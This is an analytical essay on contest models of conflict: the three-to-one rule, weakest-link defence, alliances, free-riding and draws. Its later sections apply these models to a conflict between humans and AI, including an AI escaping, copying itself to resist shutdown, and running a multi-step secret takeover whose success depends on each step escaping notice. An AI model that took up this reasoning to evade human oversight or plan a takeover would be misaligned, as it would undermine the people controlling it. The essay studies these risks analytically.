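An old military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Estimating decisiveness, m, from this rule requires assumptions about the attacker's chance of victory at that ratio and the defender's built-in advantage. If the chance is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the defender has no built-in advantage, then 3^m must equal 9, so m is 2.

But the rule usually describes attacks on defenders who do have an advantage, and it may promise much less than 90%. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) quotes a 2014 Army manual that gives defenders "over a 50 percent probability" of beating a force about three times their strength. If we take this as even odds, d must equal 3^m. The rule then fixes the multiplier for a given m and tells us nothing about m itself:

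| Decisiveness m | Multiplier d | Attacker's chance at 1 to 1 | At 3 to 1 | At 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 37% | 50% | 59% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 81 | 1% | 50% | 94% |

To choose among these rows, we would need to know how often attackers win at some other ratio.

The Army's planning ratios also fit even odds of victory better than a 90% chance. According to Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*, a 2024 manual recommends 3 to 1 for attacking a prepared or fortified position and 1 to 3 for defending one, so an attacker and a defender who face each other at that ratio are both supposed to have enough force. The recommended ratio for a counterattack on an enemy's flank is only 1 to 1.

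The Dupuy Institute, which compiles records of past battles, thinks even the 50% version is wrong. In 2019 it compared the rule with 672 division-level engagements fought between 1904 and 1991. Attackers with 1 to 1.5 times the defender's numbers won 55% of the time, and those with 2.5 to 3 times won 83%, but those with slightly more than three times won 69%. The institute's director, Christopher Lawrence, explained the drop by saying that terrain, surprise, air support and human factors all affect the results, and that averaging them out would take a much larger database.

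Older battles fit the rule even less well. In *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019), attackers won 54% of the time even when outnumbered, and their win rate showed no clear pattern as the ratio rose.

Because attackers choose their battles, these figures can understate the defender's advantage, which at face value looks small or nonexistent. The institute says of the older figures that some attackers attacked because they had better training, morale or position. The record also omits attacks that a strong position deterred, which makes such positions look weaker than they were. Commanders may also gather the largest forces against the strongest defences, which would lower the success rate at high ratios.

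Differences in army quality can also hide a defender's advantage, unless we have results with each army attacking the other. The institute's figures for the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943 include both. When the attackers had roughly equal numbers or fewer, four of five German attacks succeeded (odds of 4 to 1), as did three of ten Soviet attacks (3 to 7). Multiplying these odds cancels out German quality, because it helped German attacks as much as it hurt Soviet ones. The product is about 1.7, and its square root, 1.3, is the typical attacker's odds, which would mean a slight advantage for the attacker. But there were only 15 of these engagements, and one more German failure would have reversed the result.

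Some of the disagreement may be about where the rule applies. A commander with no overall advantage in numbers can still outnumber the enemy three to one in one sector. Suppose Alan and Bob each have 10,000 soldiers across ten sectors. If Bob spreads his evenly, Alan can attack one sector with 3,700 soldiers against 1,000 and keep 700 in each of the others. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, starts from Lanchester's square law in small sectors and asks whether a similar law holds one level up. His answer depends on how long the sides take to detect an attack, decide what to do and move forces, compared with how long a breakthrough lasts. Alan loses his local advantage if Bob's reserves arrive quickly enough.

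### Holding every point

Bob's problem is worse if losing one front means losing the war. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies contests in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. If Bob holds each of n fronts with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, he holds them all with probability p^n. The table assumes that Bob matches the attacker's input on every front and has a threefold multiplier.

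| Fronts | Bob's chance of holding all of them | Odds Bob needs on each front for an even chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 32% | 5.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 6% | 13.9 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 3 trillion | 144 to 1 |

The required odds grow roughly in proportion to the number of fronts. The higher the decisiveness, m, the fewer extra troops Bob needs to reach them. To get odds of 144 to 1 with a threefold multiplier, he needs 48 times Alan's input on each front when m is 1, but only 2.6 times when m is 4.

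When both sides choose their spending, the defender may give up. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the equilibrium for the lottery, where m is 1. Suppose Bob defends four targets against Alan, and success is worth 200 to Bob and 40 to Alan. Bob puts five times as much as Alan into every target, yet saves all four only 48% of the time. With ten targets and equal prizes, Bob spends nothing eight times in nine. When he does fight, he puts nine times as much as Alan into each target and still loses about two times in three.

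Clark and Konrad found that even with an advantage on each front, a defender's average profit reaches zero if there are enough fronts. In the lottery contest with equal prizes, this happens at two fronts without an advantage, and a threefold multiplier only raises the number of fronts to four.

The attacker's best plan depends on how decisive the contest is. In the lottery, Alan attacks every target, because the first few dollars on each are the most valuable. In the all-pay auction, he attacks at most one target, chosen at random, while Bob has to guard all of them. If there are four targets and the prize is worth 200 to Bob and 40 to Alan, Bob spends 80 on average, Alan spends 16, and Bob loses 40% of the time.

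Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions with 96 students. Attackers usually concentrated on a single target in the auction, as predicted, but they often did so in the lottery too. In the lottery, they attacked at most one target more than half the time and all four less than a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough.

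All of this assumes that the fronts are independent. One software patch can protect a thousand computers, so defending a thousand may be little harder than defending one. But because those computers share the same software, one unknown flaw can expose them all. A defender can also layer barriers so that an attacker has to get through every one. Four independent barriers that each stop half of all attacks let only about 6% through.

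### When both sides invest more

A defender's advantage can also depend on how much both sides invest. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in many conflicts, growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Their simplest case is a ground invasion. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from each side, and each defender at a point uses up two attackers. Bob doesn't know where Alan will strike, so he spreads his army evenly, while Alan fills as many points as he can to the limit. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, Bob has 100 at every point and Alan sends all of his to one of them. Bob's 100 defenders there use up 200 attackers, and the other 800 break through. With 3,000 soldiers on each side, 1,200 of Alan's break through. With 4,000 each, 800 do, and with 5,000 each, none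 do.

As both armies grow, Alan at first has more troops to send through the gaps in Bob's defence, but eventually Bob has enough soldiers to close them. Once Bob has 500 at every point, a larger army doesn't help Alan, because no more than 1,000 of his soldiers fit at any point. Better soldiers would still help. If Alan lost only one soldier per defender, 2,500 would get through with 5,000 on each side. A defence that holds against larger numbers may therefore still fail against greater intelligence, if intelligence multiplies each soldier's effectiveness.

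Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as a historical parallel. France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have favoured France.

They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and Alan, the attacker, and Bob, the defender, each find a random selection of them. If each finds 10, Alan has 9 zero-days on average, because Bob will on average have found one of Alan's ten. If each finds 50, Alan has an average of 25. If each finds 90, the average falls back to 9, and Alan has none once Bob finds every flaw.

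However, the number of zero-days overstates the defender's advantage. If Alan needs only one, Bob gains very little until he has found almost all the flaws. When each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, there is a 99% chance that Alan knows the one Bob missed. Some attacks need several flaws at once, which makes Bob's task easier. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-days.

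Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' investment. They expect such tools to help attackers first and defenders eventually, if defenders come to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Tools that lead both sides to the same flaws would favour the defender sooner. They also assume that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and users have to install it, so an organisation that neglects patching gains little from better tools.

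Not every defence improves with scale. If Bob fires two missiles at each of Alan's, and each shot has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of Alan's missiles get through. This means 4 get through if he fires 100 and 40 if he fires 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping Alan. To change this, Bob would need something like a solid wall of missiles, but they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might manage it because drones can hover and coordinate.

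### Who is the defender?

In a conflict between humans and AI, humans are the obvious defenders. They already run the armies, power stations and data centres that a hostile AI would need to control. These assets resemble a head start, and they would matter less as the AI acquired resources of its own. Humans might also have to stop every escape and every serious cyberattack, while the AI kept looking for one that worked. But humans might need only a stalemate to stay in control.

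The AI could also be the defender. If it had copied itself to many computers, people trying to shut it down would have to find every copy, because the AI might need only one to survive. But if it depended on a few power stations or chip factories, it would have to defend all of them, because losing one might be enough to stop it.

Attacker and defender roles can reverse within a single conflict, as Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) describe for states and terrorist groups. When terrorists attack a country, any success serves their purpose, so the intelligence agencies must stop every attack.

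For AI, the number of successes each side needs may matter more than which side attacks. An AI that only wanted to escape might need to succeed only once. An AI that planned to take over in secret might lose if people discovered any step in time to stop it. If the plan had 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of escaping notice, it would succeed 36% of the time. At 99% per step it would succeed 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. A sufficiently capable AI could overcome this disadvantage, but it would need to be extremely reliable at every step.

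## Can many weaker contestants offset one strong one?

Humanity is made up of many contestants, and AI may be too. Suppose Alan has an input of 10 and ten rivals have an input of 1 each, so their combined input equals his. Whether they can match him depends on decisiveness, m, and on whether they act as a single contestant.

In the ratio form, a contestant's strength is their input raised to the power m, and their chance of winning is their share of the total strength. If m is 2, Alan's input is 10 and each of his ten rivals has an input of 1, then Alan's strength is 100 and his rivals' strengths add up to 10. His chance of winning is 100/110, or about 91%. If the rivals first pool their inputs, they have a joint input of 10 and a strength of 100, so their chance of winning is 50%.

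| Decisiveness m | Alan's chance against ten separate rivals | Alan's chance if they pool | Separate rivals needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 50% | about 3 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 50% | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 91% | 50% | 100 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% | 10,000 |

Weaker contestants gain by pooling their inputs only when m exceeds 1, because doubling an input then more than doubles its strength. When m is below 1, ten small inputs have more combined strength than a single input equal to their sum, so the contestants do better separately. At m = 2, matching an opponent with a thousand times the input of each contestant would take a million contestants acting separately, but only a thousand who pooled their inputs.

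In the difference form, the benefit of pooling depends on the size of the inputs. With k at 0.04, two equal allies gain from pooling only if each has more than about 17 units. Below that, they do better as separate contestants, because the formula gives every contestant some chance of winning, even one with no input.

The table gives odds for a single free-for-all. If Alan instead fought the ten rivals one at a time and recovered fully after each fight, he would win all ten fights 39% of the time when m is 1 and 91% when m is 2.

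### When do alliances form?

Weaker contestants may want to beat Alan, but each also wants to win the prize. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studied three contestants with fixed inputs and found that two will ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, which in the ratio form means m exceeds 1. The weaker two tend to ally against the strongest.

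Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, explains why nobody gains when m is 1. Suppose Alan has 6 units, Bob 5 and Carol 2. Bob wins 5 times in 13 on his own. If he allies with Carol, they beat Alan 7 times in 13, and Bob then beats Carol 5 times in 7, so his overall chance is still 5 in 13. When m is 2, the same alliance helps both of them, as in an example that Bloch takes from the economists Tan and Wang:

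| Contestant (m = 2) | All fight separately | Bob and Carol ally, then fight each other |
|---|---|---|
| Alan, 6 units | 55% | 42% |
| Bob, 5 units | 38% | 50% |
| Carol, 2 units | 6% | 8% |

Alan has the largest input but is no longer the favourite. Tan and Wang also studied four contestants. If the strongest has more strength than the two weakest combined, the other three ally against him. If the three win, the two weakest then ally against their stronger partner.

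Alliances look less attractive when contestants choose how much to spend. Allies who share the prize each gain less from winning, and each can leave the spending to the other. Boudreau, Sanders and Shunda (2017), in *The Role of Noise in Alliance Formation and Collusion in Conflicts*, consider three equal contestants with m at 1. If the prize is $90, each spends $20 and averages a profit of $10. If two of them ally and agree to split the prize equally, they spend only $10 between them, and the chance that one of them wins falls from two in three to one in three. Their combined profit is still $20, while the outsider's rises from $10 to $40.

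Boudreau and colleagues found that this kind of alliance does benefit its members when m is below 0.245. The apparent conflict with Skaperdas arises because the allies in their model do not pool their inputs before the formula converts them into strength, so they cannot benefit from increasing returns. They gain only by spending less, and allying lowers their combined chance of winning, from 67% to 64% when m is 0.1.

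High decisiveness can help allies with limited budgets. Bloch describes a result by Kovenock and Konrad for the all-pay auction. Suppose the prize is $100, Alan can spend up to $30, and Bob and Carol can spend up to $20 each. On their own, Bob and Carol each expect no profit because Alan can outbid either of them, but together they can outbid him. Even if they then spend a fresh $20 each fighting over the prize, each makes an average profit of $15.

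### How members' efforts combine

Pooling assumes that ten people, each with an input of 1, add up to an input of 10. This is true of some tasks, such as carrying supplies, but in others only the best or worst effort matters. The next table gives a group's total input under four rules.

| What counts | Ten members with 1 each | Nine with 1, one with 0 | Nine with 1, one with 10 | Members with 1 needed to match one opponent with 10 |
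|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 10 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Best effort | 1 | 1 | 10 | No number is enough |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Complementary efforts | 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 10 |

*Axiomatization of Group Contest Success Functions* (Hausken 2016) builds on Münster's extension of Skaperdas's axioms to groups. Adding up members' efforts rests on the axiom that moving some effort from one member to another leaves the group's chance of winning unchanged, so one active member is enough to give the group a chance. When efforts are complementary, which Hausken represents with a Cobb-Douglas function, every member must contribute. The version of this function in the table multiplies the group's size by the geometric mean of its members' efforts.

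Many weaker contestants can offset a strong one when their efforts add up, or when their efforts are complementary and everyone contributes. If the weakest effort decides the result, adding members doesn't help, and each new member is another person who might fail.

When only the best attempt counts, many weaker contestants can sometimes offset a strong one, but the number of attempts they need rises steeply with the gap in skill. A hundred amateurs who all solve problems at the same fixed level are no better than one of them. If their results vary, though, more attempts make an exceptional one more likely. Suppose the quality of each attempt is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the strong contestant makes one attempt. If the strong contestant's average is one standard deviation higher, the others need about four attempts in total for an even chance of beating that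 attempt. They need about 450 if the gap is three standard deviations, and about two million if it is five.

Spreading the same total effort over more people can also change its effect. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011), in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*, compare 10,000 people who demonstrate for ten hours with 100,000 who demonstrate for one. The larger crowd might get more media coverage and have more influence on politicians. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel also cite a study in which hawks succeeded less often against larger flocks of wood pigeons, possibly because a single bird that notices the hawk alerts the whole flock.

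Complementary efforts may also encourage people to form groups. In the model in Konishi and Pan's *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (2021), alliances form when allies' efforts are moderately complementary, but no meaningful alliance forms when the efforts are too complementary or too easy to substitute for each other.

### Leaving the work to others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups find it harder than small ones to act together. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only part of the benefit, and that part usually shrinks as the group grows. This can make a larger group less likely to win than a smaller one, which economists call the group-size paradox.

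Suppose ten people compete against Alan for $100, m is 1, and the ten would split the money equally. An extra dollar from one of them brings that person only a tenth of the benefit. The ten therefore spend as much in total as one person competing for $10, and they win only one time in eleven. They do better if every member would receive the full $100, or if they can act as one:

| What the ten would win | Each decides alone | The ten act as one |
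|---|---|---|
| $100 to split equally | 9% | 50% |
| $100 for each member | 50% | 91% |

Survival and national independence are more like $100 for each member, because one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Even then, a larger group is no more likely to win if its members each choose their own effort independently, because the others cut back by as much as each newcomer adds.

Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray replied to Olson in 2001 that each additional unit of effort is often harder than the last. Ten people working one hour each may bear a much lighter total burden than one person working ten hours. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel restate the argument by setting cost equal to effort raised to some power. When the members split the prize, the larger group has the advantage if that power is above 2, meaning that doubling effort more than quadruples its cost. In the example above, the ten would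 win 50% of the time if the power were 2 and 68% if it were 3, compared with 9% if cost were proportional to effort.

Kolmar and Rommeswinkel also found that a newcomer needs less motivation to be useful when members' efforts are complementary. Suppose a group has two members, who value victory at $100 and $25. If their efforts are almost perfect substitutes, a newcomer raises the group's chance of winning only if they value victory at more than about $100. If efforts combine through a Cobb-Douglas function instead, $50 is enough.

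In experiments, people free-ride less than the simple models predict. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (2007), Abbink, Brandts and colleagues set single players against teams of four for 20 rounds. Everyone received 1,000 points per round to spend or keep, and every member of the winning side received another 1,000. In equilibrium, each side would spend 250 points. In the last five rounds, the teams spent an average of 612 and the single players 347, which would give a team about a 64% chance of winning, although the teams had four times as many points available.

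Effort within each team was very uneven. Near the end, the lowest contributors spent only 9% as much as the highest, who roughly matched the single opponent alone. In another version, two teams of four competed and members could pay to fine their teammates. Spending in the final rounds was more than twice as high as without fines, and members' efforts became much more equal. Neither team gained an advantage, because the fines raised spending on both sides. Contest spending and fines together cost more than the prize was worth.

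In *Behavior in Group Contests*, Sheremeta (2015) reviewed the experiments on group size and found that larger groups were more likely to win in all of them, even when theory favoured the smaller group. In one, three people competed against five for a prize that the winners would split equally. At the spending levels theory predicted, the smaller group had a 63% chance of winning, but the larger group was more likely to win. Sheremeta suggests this may be because people enjoy winning for its own sake or identify with their group. These feelings might be weaker among millions of strangers than in a laboratory group of five.

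How efforts combine also affects free-riding. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, Sheremeta (2011) gave each group one member who valued the prize highly and two who valued it less. When only the best effort counted, the highly motivated member contributed most of the effort. When only the weakest effort counted, almost nobody free-rode, since anyone who slacked off would have reduced the whole group's performance.

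### Dividing the prize afterwards

Allies who expect to fight over the prize have less reason to win it. Bloch's survey covers a model in which the winners then compete with each other for the prize, with m = 1. Ten winners of $100 would spend a total of $90 fighting each other, leaving an average profit of $1 each. If they foresaw this, the ten would beat Alan about 1% of the time, compared with 9% if they agreed beforehand to split the money equally.

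The group could instead divide the prize in proportion to effort. Each member would then compete as hard as they would alone, and the ten would beat Alan 91% of the time. But they would spend about $83 between them, so each would average the same 83-cent profit as under the equal split. Sheremeta's review confirms that people contribute more under the proportional rule. A group that needs to win may therefore prefer this rule, even though it doesn't raise its members' average profits.

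Distrust between allies can be useful. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) models enemies who unite against a common threat. In the model, rivalry within the alliance leads them to commit more resources in advance and free-ride less, which makes the alliance more likely to win. For example, an army that a country builds partly out of fear of its ally can also fight their common enemy.

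### The cost of fighting separately

Even allies who agree on everything can lose the benefit of their numbers if they don't fight at the same time. Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength is proportional to the square of its size. Suppose an army of y soldiers arrives in n equal parts, and the enemy destroys each part before the next arrives. The strengths of the parts add up to:

n × (y / n)² = y² / n

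An army of y soldiers that arrives in n equal groups, one after another, is only as strong as a single army of y / √n. If Bob's 1,000 soldiers arrive in four groups of 250, they are as strong as 500 soldiers arriving together. If Alan has 1,000 equally effective soldiers, he would have 968 left after fighting the first group, 935 after the second, 901 after the third and 866 after the fourth. The two armies would have been evenly matched if Bob's groups had arrived together.

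Dividing the larger army also reduces how effective the smaller army's soldiers must be to win. If Bob has ten times as many soldiers as Alan and keeps them together, Alan's soldiers must be more than 100 times as effective as Bob's for Alan to win. If Bob's soldiers arrive in ten equal groups and Alan fights the groups one at a time, Alan's soldiers need to be only a little more than ten times as effective.

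The square law gives the same result as the ratio form when m is 2, where 100 separate rivals with an input of 1 each together match one opponent with an input of 10. Under the linear law, Bob loses nothing by dividing his army, just as there is no benefit to pooling inputs when m is 1. The penalty for dividing also shrinks if Alan has to split his own army, or if Bob's later groups arrive while the earlier ones are still fighting.

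Hwang uses the square law to argue that large groups may find it easier to control free-riding. If 90 people punish 10 defectors who resist together, the punishers lose about 0.56 of a fighter on average. If the defectors resist one at a time, the loss falls to about 0.06. In his model, larger groups have an advantage as long as the defectors are even slightly worse at acting together than their punishers.

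### Human alliances and copies of AI

If m is 2, eight billion people acting separately would be an even match for an opponent with about 89,000 times one person's input. If they could pool all their inputs, they would match an opponent with eight billion times one person's input. An AI that could deal with countries or companies one at a time would therefore have a large advantage over one that faced them together.

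People defending themselves against a dangerous AI would all want to survive, and they would not need to divide that prize. But they might disagree about whether the danger was real, and each country might prefer that others paid for the defence. How their efforts combined would depend on the task. Producing equipment mostly depends on the sum of efforts, while discovering a weakness in the AI may take only one brilliant team. Keeping the AI contained could depend on the least careful organisation that had a copy.

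Governments would also have to keep their promises. Bloch cites a 1980 study that found allies had met their commitments only 27% of the time, though later research that checked the exact terms of the treaties put the figure nearer 75%. Suppose ten countries with an input of 1 each promise to pool everything against an opponent with 10, and m is 2. Their chance of winning is 50% if everyone keeps the promise, 36% if only 75% of the promised input arrives, and about 7% if only 27% arrives.

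A single powerful AI might consist of many copies. If the copies all wanted the same outcome and didn't mind which of them achieved it, they would have no reason to free-ride or fight over the prize. They could also share information quickly, so they might come closer to complete pooling than any human alliance. However, a thousand copies with the same blind spots might amount to only a few independent attempts at a problem.

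Copies might also have different aims, for example if each cared about its own survival or followed a different user's instructions. They would then face problems of free-riding and division, as people do. AI systems from competing developers might be rivals from the start, which could let humans ally with one against another.

Such an alliance could stop the strongest AI without helping the humans much. If humans were in Carol's position in the earlier example, with 2 units against AI systems with 6 and 5, allying with the weaker system would raise their own chance of final victory from 6% to 8% and their ally's from 38% to 50%.

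## What changes when a contest can end without a winner?

The standard functions that Jia and colleagues describe always produce a winner, so a side with a 3% chance of losing must have a 97% chance of winning. When draws are possible, the weaker side can stop a stronger opponent without beating it, so a side that loses 3% of the time could win anywhere from none to 97% of its contests. An argument that humans would almost never defeat a superintelligence therefore doesn't establish that the superintelligence would almost always defeat them.

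Elo chess ratings hide the same gap because they count a draw as half a win. Stockfish's odds of a little over 100 to 1 against the highest-rated human therefore describe an expected score of 99.1%, not a win rate. It could reach that score by winning 99.1% of its games and losing the rest, or by winning 98.2% and drawing the rest.

### A third contestant of constant strength

The simplest way to allow draws is to add a constant, s, to the bottom of the formula. If A and B are the two sides' strengths, meaning their inputs raised to the power m:

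Alan's probability of winning = A / (A + B + s)

Bob's chance is B / (A + B + s), and the remaining s / (A + B + s) is the chance of a draw. The economist Glenn Loury used a formula of this kind for patent races in 1979, and Blavatskyy's *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (2010) derived it from axioms. Jia and Skaperdas suggest thinking of s as the strength of a third party, "Nature", whose victory is a draw.

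Suppose Alan's strength is 10 and Bob's and Nature's are both 1. Alan wins 83% of the time, Bob wins 8%, and 8% of contests end in a draw. If Alan and Bob both become 100 times as strong while Nature's strength stays at 1, only about one contest in 1,100 is a draw. Alan then wins 91% of the time and Bob 9%, almost the same as in the lottery.

This suits contests in which both sides face an obstacle unrelated to the opponent. For instance, two laboratories may both fail to make a discovery. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) gives the example of an auction lot that stays unsold if nobody bids above the reserve price. Such failures become rarer when everyone puts in more effort.

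The formula also implies that if we learn Bob didn't win, the chance that Alan did depends only on Alan's own strength. If Alan's strength is 10, that chance is 10 in 11, whether Bob's strength was 1 or 1,000. This is reasonable for two laboratories working separately, but harder to accept for wars, because an army a hundred times stronger than Alan's that failed to win would probably have held him to a draw.

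### Winning by a clear margin

Jia (2012), in *Contests with the Probability of a Draw*, starts from noisy performances instead. A side wins only if it outperforms the other by some factor, and anything closer is a draw. With the kind of noise that produces the ratio form, this gives:

Alan's probability of winning = A / (A + c × B)

Bob's chance is B / (B + c × A), and the chance of a draw is what remains after both players' chances of winning. The threshold c is greater than 1. When m is 1, c is the factor by which the winner must outperform the loser. When m is 2 and c is 3, the winner must perform only about 1.7 times as well, because 1.7 squared is roughly 3.

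If Alan's strength is 10, Bob's is 1, and c is 3, Alan wins 77% of contests, Bob wins 3%, and 20% are draws. Making both sides 100 times as strong doesn't change these odds, because only the ratio of strengths matters. In this model, draws happen when the sides are too close for either to force a win, so they are most common between equals.

Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, derive a similar pattern in a different way. Suppose Alan, with strength A, and Bob, with strength B, compete for a promotion, and to get it one must beat the other at two tasks. If each task is a separate lottery that Alan wins with probability A / (A + B), he gets the promotion with probability (A / (A + B))². If each wins one task, nobody is promoted. More generally, the exponent can be any number k above 1. With strengths of 10 and 1 and a k of 2, Alan wins 83% of the time and Bob 0.8%.

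The next table compares the three formulas for a strong favourite. Bob's strength is always 1, and the parameters are set so that half of all contests would be draws if Alan's strength were also 1.

| Formula | Alan has 10: he wins | Draw | Bob wins | Alan has 100: he wins | Draw | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blavatskyy (s = 2) | 77% | 15% | 1 in 13 | 97% | 1.9% | 1 in 103 |
| Jia (c = 3) | 77% | 20% | 1 in 31 | 97% | 2.6% | 1 in 301 |
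| Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (k = 2) | 83% | 17% | 1 in 121 | 98% | 2.0% | 1 in 10,201 |

When Alan has a strength of 100, the formulas' estimates of his chance of winning differ by only about a percentage point, but their estimates of Bob's differ by a factor of nearly 100. In Jia's formula, almost nine in ten of the contests that Alan fails to win are draws. So a weak side's prospects may depend much more on whether a draw is good enough for it than on its chance of winning.

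### Draws in football, chess and war

*An Application of Contest Success Functions for Draws on European Soccer* (Yıldızparlak, 2018) covers nearly 11,000 matches from seven European leagues. About 27% were draws, ranging from 23% in Spain to 30% in France. The paper measures each team's input by the average market value of the players in its line-up and fits all three formulas to 10,569 of the matches.

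Jia's formula and the one with the exponent k fitted about equally well, and both did better than Blavatskyy's. Jia's formula typically gave the actual result a probability only about 1.6% higher than Blavatskyy's did, such as 25.4% instead of 25%, but over 10,000 matches a gap of that size is very unlikely to be luck. Leaving home advantage aside, the estimated c of 1.9 implies draws in 31% of matches between equally valuable teams and 21% when one team is ten times as valuable as the other. In a separate test, a larger gap in value made draws less likely, while the two teams' total value had no significant effect.

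In chess, draws also become more common as the level of play rises. The grandmaster András Adorján commissioned an analysis of games between players with similar ratings. Players rated below 2100 drew 32% of their games, while those rated 2700 or above drew 58%. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that a quarter of the games in the 1886 world championship match were draws, compared with more than three quarters of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the increase to modern players making far fewer mistakes. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) models this pattern by letting the chance of a draw rise with the two players' average strength.

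Draws have become most common in correspondence chess, whose rules allow players to consult computers. Jon Edwards won its 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he reports that strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win.

When both sides improve equally, draws become rarer in Blavatskyy's formula, stay equally common in Jia's, and become more common in chess. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both players play perfectly, in which case a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. If a conflict between humans and AI worked like this, giving both sides better tools would produce more stalemates. But that would only help a side good enough to avoid losing mistakes, and a player much weaker than the opponent usually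 isn't.

Yıldızparlak warns that his results might not hold for military conflicts, and there is no reason to expect wars to end in draws as often as football or chess games do. It also isn't obvious which wars to count as draws. The Korean War ended in 1953 with the front line close to the pre-war border, so it was roughly a territorial draw. But North Korea had invaded to conquer the South, and it failed. A researcher using a catalogue such as the Correlates of War would have to settle many cases like this before calculating the share of wars that ended in stalemate.

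A stalemate does not necessarily show that the sides were equally strong. McAfee (2000), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, models two sides that fight repeatedly over territory and choose how much effort to make each time. In one kind of equilibrium they fight until one of them has lost everything, and in the other they stop fighting. A stronger side might accept a standoff because further gains would take more effort than they were worth.

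### Who benefits from a draw?

If Alan wants to conquer Bob, and Bob only wants to keep what he has, a draw is a success for Bob. When Alan's strength is 10 and Bob's is 1, counting draws as successes raises Bob's chance of success from 8% to 17% in Blavatskyy's formula (with s at 1) and from 3% to 23% in Jia's (with c at 3).

These correspond to the two kinds of defender's advantage. If every draw counts as a win for Bob, Blavatskyy's constant becomes a headstart of s for him, and Jia's threshold becomes a multiplier of c on his strength. Yu starts from headstarts instead, and shows that a contest with them can be read as having two stages. Effort may decide the winner in the first stage, and if it doesn't, the headstarts decide who gets the prize in the second.

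The value the stronger side places on a draw also affects how much it spends, and therefore the odds. Suppose the prize is $100, m is 1 and k is 2, and Bob spends the only $5 he has. If a draw is worthless to Alan, he does best to spend about $24, which gives him a 68% chance of winning and a 3% chance of losing. If a draw is worth $50 to him, he does best to spend only about $17. His chance of winning then falls to 60%, his chance of losing rises to 5%, and the chance of a draw rises from 29% to 35%.

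Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak prove a more general version, in which a more valuable draw reduces total effort when one side is short of resources. The richer side reduces its effort and lets its lead shrink, while the poorer side lacks the resources to respond. They suggest this may explain why football leagues began awarding three points for a win instead of two in the 1980s, which made a draw worth less relative to a win.

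When the sides are equal, the possibility of a draw can raise or lower effort. Suppose a draw pays nothing and happens 26% of the time between equals. For a $100 prize with m at 1, each side spends $26.54 in the formula with the exponent k and $23.25 in Jia's, compared with $25 when draws are impossible. Jia also found that his formulas can have more than one equilibrium, in which case the formula alone isn't enough to predict how much each side will spend.

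### When the contest starts again

A draw often leaves both sides able to fight again. If Alan and Bob keep replaying until one of them wins, with strengths of 10 and 1 as before, Alan's overall chance of victory is:

- 91% in Blavatskyy's formula, the same as in the lottery
- 96% in Jia's formula with c at 3
- 99% in Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak's formula with k at 2, the same as doubling m in the ratio form

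Draws protect a weak side only if they are final. If each draw leads to a rematch, a rule that makes winning harder can help the favourite, because it prevents a larger share of the weak side's wins than of the favourite's.

Repetition can also undo a side that is the heavy favourite every time. If a side has the same chance q of final defeat in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of having been defeated after n rounds is:

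1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance of defeat per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

A side with a 1% chance of defeat in each round is more likely than not to have lost after 69 rounds. With any constant chance of defeat per round, losing becomes nearly certain if the contest continues long enough.

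The chance need not stay constant, though. If it starts at 5% and halves each round because the side learns from every attack, the total stays below about 10% no matter how many rounds there are. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles each round because the opponent is growing stronger, the total reaches 72% after ten rounds. In McAfee's model, a side becomes less likely to win the next battle as it gets closer to losing.

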